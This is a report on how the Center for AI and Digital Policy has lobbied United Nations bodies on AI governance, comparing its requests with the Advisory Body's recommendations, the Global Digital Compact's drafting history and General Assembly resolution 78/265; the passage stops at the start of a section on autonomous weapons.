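# The Center for AI and Digital Policy and United Nations AI Governance

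## What is CAIDP, and how does it take part in UN work on AI?

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is a non-profit research and advocacy group in Washington, DC. It urges governments and international organisations, including the United Nations, to adopt rules for artificial intelligence based on human rights and the rule of law. Since 2022, CAIDP has asked the UN to have governments report on AI's effects on rights, to prohibit some uses of AI, and to appoint an independent expert on AI and human rights. Over the same period, the UN adopted its first general texts on AI, parts of which resemble CAIDP's proposals. CAIDP has no vote at the UN, and the resemblance does not show that it influenced the texts.

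### The organisation

Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer, founded CAIDP in 2020 and is its executive director. He had earlier co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), according to his Georgetown Law biography, and he led it until 2020. CAIDP began inside the Michael Dukakis Institute (2020), a policy institute in Boston, which announced on 1 July 2020 that Rotenberg was joining it to launch the centre. CAIDP has since become a separate charity. In its profile, CAIDP names Merve Hickok as president and policy director, and lists individuals and foundations as donors, including Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Omidyar Network.

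CAIDP's main publication is *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a yearly index that rates and ranks countries on their AI policies. The first edition, in 2020, covered 30 countries, according to the entry *Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)* in InfluenceWatch, a database of advocacy groups. By early 2025, the index covered 80. CAIDP also trains people in AI policy and publishes a weekly newsletter.

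Much of CAIDP's advocacy consists of answering public consultations on AI held by governments and international bodies. It also writes uninvited when it thinks an issue needs attention. Its website lists seven statements for March 2025 alone, with recipients including three committees of the US Congress, the White House science office, the government of Lesotho and a commission on military AI. At that rate, submissions to the UN are routine for CAIDP, and a submission alone is weak evidence that anyone at the UN acted on it.

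### The Universal Guidelines for AI

CAIDP regularly asks governments and UN bodies to adopt The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (October 2018), a one-page statement of twelve principles. The guidelines give individuals two rights: to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors and logic behind it, and to have a person make the final determination.

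Eight obligations fall on the institutions responsible for AI systems. They must:

- make their responsibility for a system public;
- prevent unfair bias;
- evaluate a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it;
- ensure that its decisions are accurate, reliable and valid;
- establish where its data came from and whether the data are any good;
- control the safety risks of systems that direct physical devices;
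- secure systems against cyberattack;
- terminate a system if human control of it is no longer possible.

The last two principles prohibit any institution from keeping a secret profiling system and any national government from keeping a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents. In a memorandum that accompanied the guidelines, The Public Voice explained that the scoring ban covers only governments because competition and regulation might restrain a private company's score. Nothing would counterbalance a government's score, which would determine in advance how a person is treated in many areas of life. The memorandum also qualifies the right to a human decision. Where a person cannot make the decision beforehand, as with each move of a self-driving car, the principle requires a human assessment after something has gone wrong.

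These prohibitions are narrow, and neither mentions facial recognition or weapons. In a later submission to a UN human rights body, CAIDP (2025) went further and called for prohibitions on biometric categorisation, emotion recognition and biometric mass surveillance. Advocates call such prohibitions "red lines" because they apply whatever safeguards an operator offers. A government could therefore endorse the Universal Guidelines in full and still permit systems that CAIDP wants banned.

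In the same submission, CAIDP wrongly wrote that it had launched the guidelines in 2018, almost two years before it existed. As OpenGov Asia reported, they were issued by The Public Voice, a group that EPIC had established. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) quotes Rotenberg as EPIC's president and reports endorsements from more than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations (NGOs). CAIDP's own 2023 page, *Universal Guidelines for AI*, credits a broad group of computer scientists, human rights experts, NGO advocates and scientific societies. CAIDP's connection to the guidelines is through Rotenberg, who helped to draft them at EPIC and then made them a foundation of CAIDP's work.

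### Which UN bodies decide what

CAIDP has addressed its requests to several parts of the UN, whose powers differ a good deal.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do about AI | Does this bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General | One official, whom the General Assembly appoints on the Security Council's recommendation | Propose policies, convene expert groups | No |
| General Assembly | All 193 member states, with one vote each | Adopt resolutions, create panels and forums, adopt the text of a treaty | Resolutions on AI only recommend; a treaty binds the states that join it |
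| Human Rights Council | 47 states, which the General Assembly elects | Adopt resolutions, request reports, appoint Special Rapporteurs (independent experts on one subject) | No |
| High Commissioner for Human Rights | One official, who heads an office in Geneva | Publish reports, advise governments, make public appeals | No |
| Human Rights Committee | 18 independent experts, whom the parties to one treaty elect | Review how those states apply the treaty | The treaty binds; the Committee's recommendations do not |

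The Human Rights Committee is a body of experts, unlike the similarly named Human Rights Council, which governments run. The Committee oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 (the Covenant), which protects privacy, fair trial, free assembly and similar rights. The Covenant does not mention AI, but its duties still apply when a government uses an AI system to watch, arrest or sort people. This makes the Covenant the strongest legal instrument in CAIDP's early UN work.

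OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), requested by the Human Rights Council, analyzes how the use of AI by states and businesses affects the right to privacy. Michelle Bachelet, the High Commissioner for Human Rights at the time, then called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights, until adequate safeguards exist, and for a ban on applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Governments were not required to do either, but advocates could now cite a senior UN official, and CAIDP has cited Bachelet ever since.

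### How a group without a vote takes part

The easiest way for outside groups to take part in UN work is to answer a UN office's call for written input. In 2025, CAIDP answered a questionnaire from an advisory committee of the Human Rights Council on technology-facilitated violence against women and girls. In response to a question about which international bodies were best placed to tackle the problem, CAIDP argued for a Special Rapporteur on AI and human rights, a post it was already campaigning for. The submission is fairly typical of CAIDP's approach, which is to fit its standing requests to the subject the UN has chosen.

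CAIDP also takes part in UN processes that involve more than a questionnaire. For the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology and AI, CAIDP says it sent several rounds of written comments and joined consultations and roundtables. It has also written several letters to the leadership of the Human Rights Council. Around the General Assembly's session of autumn 2025, Rotenberg and a CAIDP fellow, Ayca Ariyoruk, attended AI policy events in New York, and CAIDP then held an online briefing. CAIDP's leaders also write for the press. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), published in November, argued that the choice of a successor to Secretary-General António Guterres comes at a critical moment for AI governance.

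NGOs can also apply for "consultative status" with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which lets them attend certain meetings and speak. The council's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2025 resumed session* (2025) records 614 applications before the committee at that session. The International Commission of Jurists (ICJ) has used this kind of access to address the Human Rights Council on AI and privacy. CAIDP does not list the status in its profile. A group can answer an open call without it, but only states vote in either case.

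### The statement of December 2022

CAIDP made its first substantial human rights request to the UN on 9 December 2022, the day before Human Rights Day. It sent the request to the High Commissioner and copied the Secretary-General's technology envoy. CAIDP recommended that the UN encourage countries to report on AI's impact on the rights in the Covenant, and presented this as a continuation of Bachelet's work. The extracts in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence* cover eleven articles of the Covenant. Each entry describes a danger and ends with a nearly identical recommendation that states parties assess AI's impact on the right in question.

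Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. CAIDP argued that AI deepens such interference by increasing the collection and use of personal data. It gave two examples from the pandemic: systems that flagged people as possibly infected and required them to isolate, and systems that predicted students' grades and disadvantaged those from public schools and poorer neighbourhoods. The first example fits the article well. A government reporting on it would have to name the law that allowed the system and show that the intrusion was reasonable, because the Committee treats even lawful interference as arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the circumstances. The grading example is mainly about discrimination and would fit better under article 26.

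Article 14, on fair trial, guarantees equality before the courts and a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. CAIDP was concerned about systems that flag likely suspects and future reoffenders using arrest records, crime statistics, social media posts and travel records, data that it called often biased and inaccurate. Some of these systems affect trials only indirectly. A map that predicts burglaries guides police patrols and may never be used in court, whereas a reoffending score that a judge reads before sentencing plainly affects the hearing. CAIDP's sharpest point about criminal justice comes under article 9, on liberty, where, unlike in most of the statement, it proposed a rule that a government could adopt or reject. It stated that an AI assessment should not by itself count as grounds for reasonable suspicion, because such predictions are only probabilistic.

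The entry on article 26, equal protection of the law, is the shortest of the three. CAIDP wrote that AI models sort and profile people by personal characteristics, and that this discrimination can violate the article. But sorting people is not always discrimination. A tax office sorts people by income, and the Covenant allows distinctions that have reasonable and objective grounds. To learn whether a system violates the article, a government would have to compare the system's results for different groups and then justify the differences. CAIDP did not ask for that, at least in the extracts. A ministry could satisfy the request to "assess the impact" with a paragraph, because the request does not specify who should do the assessing, by what method or for which systems.

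Article 40 already obliges every party to report on how it implements the Covenant. Under the procedure that many states now use, the Committee first sends a list of questions, and the government's answers form its report. Türkiye (2023) filed its second report this way, a year late. The Committee then questions a government delegation in public, publishes its conclusions (the "concluding observations") and later checks on selected recommendations. CAIDP's idea required no new treaty or institution, only that the lists include a question about AI. But the Committee writes the lists, and the High Commissioner, to whom CAIDP had written, can only encourage it to add the question.

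CAIDP reports no reply or result in its summary of past UN statements, and there is no sign that the UN issued the general encouragement it asked for. Individual uses of AI do come up in the Committee's reviews, but this began before CAIDP wrote. In July 2022 Biometric Update's *UN Human Rights Committee expected to question Ireland's plans for facial recognition* described a submission about those plans from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. In May 2024 the Committee voiced concern about British police using facial recognition at peaceful gatherings. Privacy International's *UN Human Rights Committee urges United Kingdom to respect the right to privacy* covers both that finding and the group's own submission, which had called for a ban on live facial recognition. In both cases an NGO had given evidence about one technology in one country to the experts reviewing that country, which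 looks like a more promising route than a general appeal to the High Commissioner.

The Committee would have moved slowly even if it had been willing. In March 2026 it reported public dialogues with only 12 states over its two latest sessions, having lost a third session to the UN's financial crisis (UN Geneva, *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session*, 2026). At that pace, it would take about fifteen years to reach all 175 parties to the Covenant. CAIDP repeated the reporting idea in its comments on the Global Digital Compact, again naming privacy, fair trial and equal protection. By then the UN had begun building separate processes for AI, and CAIDP turned most of its attention to them.

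The main UN processes and CAIDP's requests run in this order:

- **December 2022:** CAIDP's request for reporting on AI under the Covenant.
- **October 2023 to September 2024:** the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts to which CAIDP sent a five-point plan.
- **March 2024:** a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.
- **From 2024:** CAIDP's campaign for a Special Rapporteur on AI and human rights.
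- **September 2024:** the Global Digital Compact.
- **26 August 2025:** the General Assembly resolution on an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum; the date is from Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*.
- **25 September 2025:** the launch meeting of the Global Dialogue, which the United Nations' *News and Resources* page describes as informal.
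- **July 2026:** the first full Global Dialogue, in Geneva, on which Stanciuc (2026), in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*, reported.

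## What did CAIDP ask the Secretary-General's advisory body for, and what did the body recommend?

António Guterres announced the Advisory Body in a speech to the Security Council on 18 July 2023. In the passage that CAIDP reproduces on its website, he welcomed calls for a new UN entity to help govern AI and named three models for it: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published climate research for governments. He said he would convene a group of experts as a first step to report on the options.

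The UN Secretariat then asked the public for papers of about 2,000 words on AI governance, due by 30 September. The UN said on its *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* page that a planning committee would read them and that the new body would have them as background, "with attribution". Guterres appointed the members on 26 October. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

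### The five-point plan

CAIDP probably wrote its plan in answer to that call. The file name ends in "3092023", which fits the deadline of 30 September 2023 but could also mean 3 September. By either date, Guterres had given his speech and the Advisory Body had no members yet.

In CAIDP's own summary, the plan urged the Advisory Body to:

1. examine how countries already regulate and use AI;
2. back the Universal Guidelines;
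3. set clear bans on some types and uses of AI;
4. create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) to track how AI affects society;
5. continue carrying out the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021.

The request for a review of national policies suited CAIDP, which already rates countries' policies in a yearly index. CAIDP did not specify in the summary whether it wanted a single survey or a standing procedure for holding countries to account. A survey would have been well within the powers of a temporary group of experts, but a standing procedure would have needed the agreement of governments.

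The Universal Guidelines were harder for a UN body to support because governments had no part in issuing them, whereas states had negotiated UNESCO's recommendation. An expert group that wanted its advice adopted had good reason to build on the UNESCO text and leave out the Guidelines.

The summary does not list the systems CAIDP wanted prohibited, so it is unclear how much the request added to existing texts. The Universal Guidelines contained two bans, and UNESCO's recommendation opposes the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. A government that followed both texts would already have accepted several prohibitions.

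The UNESCO request also overlapped with the policy review. UNESCO helps countries carry out the recommendation by assessing how ready their laws, society, education and science, economy and infrastructure are for AI. The panel was therefore the only proposal in the plan that clearly required a new institution.

### The interim report and its critics

The Advisory Body published its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after its appointment. It set out five guiding principles, among them that AI governance should rest on the UN Charter and international human rights law. It then listed seven "institutional functions". These were jobs that somebody ought to do internationally, and the Advisory Body put off the question of who should do them:

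1. regularly assess where AI is heading and what the consequences may be;
2. make the governance efforts of different countries compatible and ground them in international norms;
3. develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk management;
4. help countries to use AI for economic and social benefit;
5. cooperate on training people, sharing computing power and building datasets;
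6. monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies;
7. secure compliance and accountability, based on norms.

The functions run roughly from easy to difficult. Scientists can assess a technology without power over anyone, but ensuring compliance requires somebody with authority to check what governments and companies do. The Advisory Body did not rule out that the world would need binding rules and enforcement.

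The assessment function was close to the panel CAIDP had proposed. The Advisory Body compared this function to the climate panel and suggested that independent experts might report as often as every six months. The prohibitions CAIDP wanted would have fallen under compliance, because a ban has little effect without monitoring.

David Kaye, a law professor and former UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, reviewed the report in Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*. He found some of its insights exciting for a UN document, particularly those on the concentration of power in the AI industry and the uneven spread of harm. He also noticed some wavering on self-regulation, because the Advisory Body at first seemed to welcome the industry's own initiatives, then warned that in many countries AI governance can amount to companies policing themselves. Kaye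 read the report overall as a call for regulation in the public interest, but he thought its guiding principles were somewhat abstract and its value was not yet clear.

Two human rights groups, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, made a more specific criticism. Their draft report, *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024), objected that the Advisory Body had held up existing institutions as examples of cooperation without analysing how effective they were or how such models would affect human rights. This is a fair objection to the panel as well. The climate panel has produced authoritative science for decades while emissions have kept rising, so anyone copying it for AI should have some idea of how its reports affect what governments do.

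The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, filed comments on the interim report on 28 March 2024, three days before the UN's deadline for feedback. CCIA (2024) noted that it had recently given similar feedback on the Global Digital Compact and on Singapore's proposed framework for generative AI. Like CAIDP, it was repeating an established position across consultations.

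### CAIDP's comments

CAIDP also commented on the Advisory Body's work. By its own account, it proposed a ban on AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, the wording Bachelet's office used in 2021. It asked for AI policies based on UNESCO's recommendation and the Universal Guidelines, and for a Special Rapporteur on AI and human rights. It also stressed capacity-building and a fair share in AI governance for the Global South.

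It is unclear whether these comments were on the interim report or the final one. CAIDP gives no date and calls the document "AI for Humanity", and both reports have the same title. The interim report is more likely because the UN had invited comments on it. However, CAIDP's list is roughly chronological, and the comments come after a statement for the General Assembly session that opened in September 2024, the month of the final report, which suggests they were on the final report.

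If CAIDP commented on the interim report, its comments would have reached the Advisory Body during drafting and could have influenced the final report. Comments on the final report would have come too late to change it.

The comments show a change in CAIDP's priorities. The Special Rapporteur is not in the five-point plan, and the IPAI is not in CAIDP's summary of the comments. CAIDP may have dropped the panel because the Advisory Body had already taken up the idea.

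### The seven recommendations

The UN AI Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024, days before world leaders met to adopt the Global Digital Compact. The report argued for a larger UN role on the grounds that many countries were missing from existing arrangements. According to IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, only seven of the 193 UN member states had joined all seven of the prominent recent initiatives on AI governance, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

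The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

1. **An international scientific panel on AI.** Independent experts would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, with shorter reports in between.
2. **A policy dialogue on AI governance.** Governments and others would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings to compare practices and, if they wished, share information about serious incidents.
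3. **An AI standards exchange.** Standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and technical standards and look for gaps.
4. **A capacity development network.** Linked training centres would offer expertise, computing power and data to people in countries that lack them.
5. **A global fund for AI.** Public and private donors would pay into it, and the money would go to the countries with the fewest resources.
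6. **A global AI data framework.** This would set common standards for AI training data, including records of where the data came from.
7. **An AI office in the UN Secretariat.** A small staff would support the other proposals and advise the Secretary-General.

GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* quotes the fund's stated aim, to "put a floor under the AI divide". Much of the list has a similar purpose, which is to give more countries information, a part in discussions and access to the technology. None of the seven recommendations would give the UN power to stop a government or company from using an AI system. They also don't propose a separate institution for emergencies or compliance, the most demanding functions in the interim report.

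In a section headed "An international AI agency?", the Advisory Body considered the kind of institution Guterres had raised when he referred to the IAEA, but decided against recommending one for the time being. It was wary of the practical difficulty of building a large international institution and preferred a network of bodies with a light central office. It thought governments might have to consider an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

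Guterres had himself given a reason to doubt the nuclear model in his July speech, when he pointed out that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world leaving very little trace. Inspectors can count fuel rods to check that none are missing, but this doesn't work for AI models because copying one leaves the original in place. An AI agency would have to monitor something easier to count, such as large data centres, and would need states' permission to inspect them.

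Some critics thought even the lighter design went too far. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly*, Cameron Kerry (2024), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, responded to a leaked draft three weeks before publication. He argued that growing networks of governments and experts had already produced unprecedented cooperation on AI, and that the UN should concentrate on access to AI and capacity-building rather than build a superstructure over those networks. On that view, the fund and the training network were the useful part of the package, and the new forums risked duplicating work under way elsewhere.

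### How the requests compare with the recommendations

The table compares CAIDP's requests with the final report's seven recommendations. The requests in the first five rows come from the 2023 plan, and the rest come from the later comments.

| CAIDP's request | Closest passage among the recommendations | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Review national AI policies and practices | Recommendation 2: governments share good practice in a dialogue, but nobody reviews them | Partial |
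| Support the Universal Guidelines for AI | None of the seven adopts or endorses them | No |
| Prohibit certain AI applications and systems | None of the seven prohibits a system or use | No |
| Create an international panel on AI | Recommendation 1: an independent scientific panel with a yearly report | Full |
| Continue carrying out UNESCO's recommendation | None of the seven is devoted to this | No |
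| Ban AI that cannot comply with human rights law | None of the seven contains a ban | No |
| Appoint a Special Rapporteur on AI and human rights | None of the seven creates the post | No |
| Build capacity in the Global South | Recommendations 4 and 5: a training network and a fund | Full |

The match on capacity-building is weak evidence of CAIDP's influence. The Advisory Body had covered talent, computing power and data in its interim report, and governments from the Global South had far more weight on the issue than an NGO in Washington. The match on the panel is rated "full", but the proposals differed slightly. CAIDP wanted a body to monitor AI's effects on society, while the Advisory Body gave equal place to the technology's capabilities and opportunities.

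The advisory body's membership helps explain why its report left out the prohibitions. The members included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as academics from China and the United States. They served in a personal capacity, and the UN AI Advisory Body described the text as a "majority consensus", meaning that no member had to endorse every point. Such a group would have struggled to agree on a list of banned systems. A panel to study the evidence was easier to accept because it committed no one to a conclusion in advance.

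### Did the plan inform the report?

In November 2026, Hickok and colleagues, writing for CAIDP, described the five-point plan as "a contribution that informed the report's recommendations". They singled out the proposal for an international panel.

The statement is plausible if "informed" means only that the plan was among the papers available to the Advisory Body, since the UN had undertaken to read what it received. But IISD reports that more than 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent written input, so being read did not set the plan apart. Other submissions went to the UN's technology envoy in the same few days, including the Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023) on 29 September and the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the United Nations on Global AI Governance* (2023) a day later.

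The idea of an international AI panel, and even the name, predated CAIDP's proposal, which weakens the stronger reading that the Advisory Body recommended a panel because CAIDP had proposed one. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy, reported that France and Canada had announced an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence", also shortened to IPAI, at the time of a G7 conference in Montreal in December 2018. The French government's draft fact sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, provided for a steering committee, working groups, a secretariat and a yearly meeting of experts. Participating countries would commit to considering the panel's conclusions. The project went ahead in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI.

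By the summer of 2023 the comparison with the climate panel was common. Guterres made it in July. The same month, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, proposed an intergovernmental commission to build expert consensus on advanced AI. By September, a United Nations University note, *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, had cited the paper. In August, the month before the deadline, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman called for a global scientific body on AI, modelled on the climate panel, in their *Foreign Affairs* article *The AI Power Paradox*. Bremmer later joined the Advisory Body and became one of its rapporteurs.

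Governments at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain provided a working example in November 2023, when they commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The group published an interim version in May 2024, four months before the Advisory Body finished.

Hickok and colleagues do not cite any sentence, footnote or annex in which the Advisory Body credits the five-point plan, although the UN had promised attribution. CAIDP does not make the claim in its 2026 index either. Its account of the UN mentions the creation of the Scientific Panel but not the plan.

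Comparing CAIDP's requests with the recommendations also counts against a large role for CAIDP. The Universal Guidelines were the request most particular to CAIDP, and an endorsement of them would have been good evidence that its paper had made a difference, but the recommendations do not mention them. The Advisory Body did recommend the panel, but that idea already had the Secretary-General's attention before CAIDP wrote. CAIDP backed the panel early, and its paper may have slightly strengthened the case, but there is no good evidence that the recommendation would have been different without the paper.

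## How far did the Global Digital Compact and the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions match CAIDP's requests?

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. The Compact covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider declaration from the same summit. That year, the General Assembly also adopted two resolutions on civilian AI and two on military uses.

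### What CAIDP asked of the Compact

CAIDP sent its first request to the facilitators, the ambassadors who ran the negotiations. According to its own summary, it urged them to propose transparent and democratic procedures for governing AI. It also wanted meaningful participation by civil society, and reporting on how AI affects privacy, fair trials and equal protection. The summary lists this request, undated, before the five-point plan of September 2023, so CAIDP probably made it earlier that year, when the UN was still collecting ideas and had no draft.

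In 2024, CAIDP wrote a letter urging changes to the draft Compact. The two sentences CAIDP quotes from the letter praise the UN's progress and mention the need for enough capacity and resources to keep pace with AI, but they don't specify the changes. CAIDP's 2025 submission, *Safeguarding Women and Girls in the Digital Era*, cites its "Statement to the UN Global Digital Compact on AI and Human Rights" of 5 August 2024, which may be the same document as the letter. The submission reuses the letter's phrase about capacity and resources to argue for a Special Rapporteur, so CAIDP may have asked for that post in August 2024 too. It is unclear whether CAIDP also repeated the request for reporting on the three rights.

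By August, it was late to ask for changes. Diplomats had already put a third revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless a state objects by a deadline, and states had objected. In the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales and other organisations complained that this revision, unlike the earlier ones, had not been made public. An outside group writing in early August may therefore have been commenting on wording that diplomats had already replaced. The secrecy also fell short of the open procedures CAIDP had asked for.

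### From the zero draft to the adopted text

The facilitators released a first version, the "zero draft", in April 2024. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces it. Revisions followed on 15 May (the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, 2024) and 26 June (a second United Nations draft). The table compares these drafts with the adopted text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, on the points closest to CAIDP's requests.

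| Subject | Zero draft, April | Revisions | Adopted text, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | States "commit to adhere" to it | May: a "voluntary" instrument; June: states take it into account | States take it into account |
| Laws on surveillance and encryption | Consistent with norms on privacy, free expression, due process, access to information and recourse | May: in compliance with international law | Same as May |
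| Human rights safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards" | June: adds due diligence, oversight and remedies | Same as June |
| Advice on technology and human rights | Secretary-General to propose a new advisory service | June: a service within existing resources | A service within the existing mandate, with voluntary funding |
| Who takes part in the AI dialogue | Experts from civil society, universities, companies and governments | May: government experts, with outside support; June: states, with outside input | Governments and all relevant stakeholders |
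| Reporting by states | Voluntary yearly reports on the Compact through an online portal | June: no portal | Secretary-General to map how the UN and others carry out the Compact |

The main commitments on AI are in paragraphs 55 and 56. In paragraph 55, states say they will assess where AI is heading, make their approaches to governing it compatible, build capacity, and promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems. The last commitment, added in June, is close to CAIDP's general outlook, but it concerns the transparency of AI systems rather than what CAIDP had asked for, which was transparency in how governments make decisions about AI.

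The item on compatibility became weaker. The June draft still referred to interoperable norms, safety standards and risk management. In the adopted version, states support compatibility by sharing best practices and promoting common understanding, which they can do without changing their own rules.

Paragraph 56 commits states to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The zero draft required the panel to report every six months and the June draft required a report every year, but the final version sets no interval. Negotiators nearly excluded civil society from the dialogue. In May, they replaced it with a "contact group" of government experts, but they restored the dialogue in June and opened it to all relevant stakeholders in the final text. The June draft also introduced the phrase "meaningful participation of all stakeholders", which is almost exactly what CAIDP had requested.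 But the phrase is common in UN documents, and many other groups were asking for the same thing. Governments would then negotiate the terms of both bodies among themselves and consult everyone else.

CAIDP did not get the reporting it requested. The portal in the zero draft would not have met the request either, because states would have reported on the Compact as a whole, and a government could have described its progress on school broadband and left out police use of AI. The surveillance clause came closer to what CAIDP wanted, as it originally named privacy and due process. The later wording, "in compliance with international law", gives advocates less to cite because it no longer names the rights a surveillance law must respect. It is not necessarily weaker in law, because international law includes the Covenant's protections for privacy and fair trial.

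CAIDP had asked the Advisory Body to support continued work on UNESCO's recommendation. The zero draft of the Global Digital Compact included a promise to adhere to the recommendation, which would have given it the backing of the whole UN membership. About six weeks later, that promise was replaced with "taking into account", which means only that a government should consider the recommendation.

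The Compact doesn't prohibit any use of AI. States did promise to refrain from internet shutdowns, so they were willing to rule out a specific practice when they could agree on one.

The civil society groups that followed the talks gave a mixed verdict. In the July brief, Derechos Digitales and its co-signatories had human rights concerns about the draft. After the adoption, a joint statement in *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*, published by the London-based freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19, welcomed the human rights framework and the role for non-governmental groups, but called for greater and more concrete commitments. CAIDP was more generous in its 2026 index, which described the Compact as the "first universal agreement on the governance of AI". That is debatable, because the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on AI by consensus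 six months earlier. ARTICLE 19's verdict fits the drafting history better. The general principles survived and in places grew stronger, but most of the provisions that would have required action by a set date became weaker.

### Two resolutions on civilian AI

Resolution 78/265 was the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI. The United States led it, more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. It encourages governments to develop rules for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, to protect human rights throughout a system's life, and to help poorer countries gain access to the technology.

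China led resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, also without a vote and with more than 140 sponsors. It deals with capacity-building, meaning training, technology and international cooperation to help developing countries use AI. CAIDP had also stressed capacity-building for the Global South, but so had most developing countries, and the resolution would almost certainly have looked the same without CAIDP.

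Both resolutions are limited to non-military AI, and neither binds states. The American resolution, 78/265, puts more weight on safety and rights, while the Chinese one puts more on access. Each country supported the other's resolution. Some civil society groups thought that 78/265 promised too little on access. Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI* objected that it called for "stronger partnerships" to close the digital divide when funding commitments were urgently needed.

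### Where "refrain from or cease" came from

The passage of resolution 78/265 that matters most for CAIDP calls on states and, where applicable, other stakeholders to "refrain from or cease" using two kinds of AI system: those that are "impossible" to run lawfully under international human rights law, and those that create "undue risks" for people's enjoyment of their rights.

The two parts correspond to the ban and the moratorium that Bachelet called for as High Commissioner in September 2021. The match is close enough that the drafters probably drew on her wording, directly or through later UN texts, but they softened it. Bachelet's ban would have required governments to stop others from using such systems, and her moratorium covered sales as well as use. The resolution only calls on those who use the systems to stop.

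The dates suggest that CAIDP took the language from the UN. CAIDP highlighted Bachelet's call in its 2022 index and later proposed the same ban to the Advisory Body. In a submission on autonomous weapons, CAIDP dates its comments on the Advisory Body's interim report to 30 March 2024. If these are the comments that contained the proposal, as seems likely, CAIDP sent them nine days after the Assembly had adopted its resolution. (The date also means that the comments arrived in time for the Advisory Body to consider them for its final report.)

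CAIDP's list of its statements to the UN doesn't include one on resolution 78/265. In February 2025, CAIDP quoted the passage as an existing UN norm and did not claim any part in drafting it. CAIDP may have helped to keep Bachelet's proposal under discussion, but other groups were doing that too. In April 2024, a joint statement in ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development* strongly commended the passage and noted that getting such messages across had been "an uphill battle". It urged states to heed the call when negotiating the Compact, but states did not include the call in any published draft or the final text.

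### Why the call is not a red line

The passage in resolution 78/265 doesn't name any prohibited uses of AI, as a red line would, so a government that wants to keep a system can argue that the call doesn't apply to it.

CAIDP wants biometric mass surveillance prohibited outright. Under the resolution, a government whose police scan faces in a public square would first ask whether it is "impossible" to run the system lawfully, which is a demanding test. The police could limit the system to a short list of suspects, delete the other images and obtain a judge's approval, and then argue that it complies. Critics could reply that scanning everyone still poses an "undue" risk, but deciding what is undue means weighing the harm against the benefit, which a red line is meant to rule out.

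The resolution also leaves the judgment to the government that operates the system and provides no outside body to check it. But a general standard, unlike a list of banned uses, can cover technology nobody has thought of yet. It could become more like a red line if courts or national laws applied it to particular systems.

In the same submission where it quoted the resolution, CAIDP still listed the "absence of clear red lines" as a gap in the rules. It asked for red lines again in its *Statement to the UN General Assembly on AI Governance*, dated 22 September 2025.

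### Autonomous weapons

None of these texts could have met CAIDP's requests on weapons. States limited the Compact to "the non-military domain" and removed the June draft's reference to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

The General Assembly dealt with weapons separately. In resolution 78/241 of December 2023, it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on lethal autonomous weapons systems. These systems have no agreed definition, but many governments use one from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which describes autonomous weapons as systems designed to select and engage targets without human intervention once activated.

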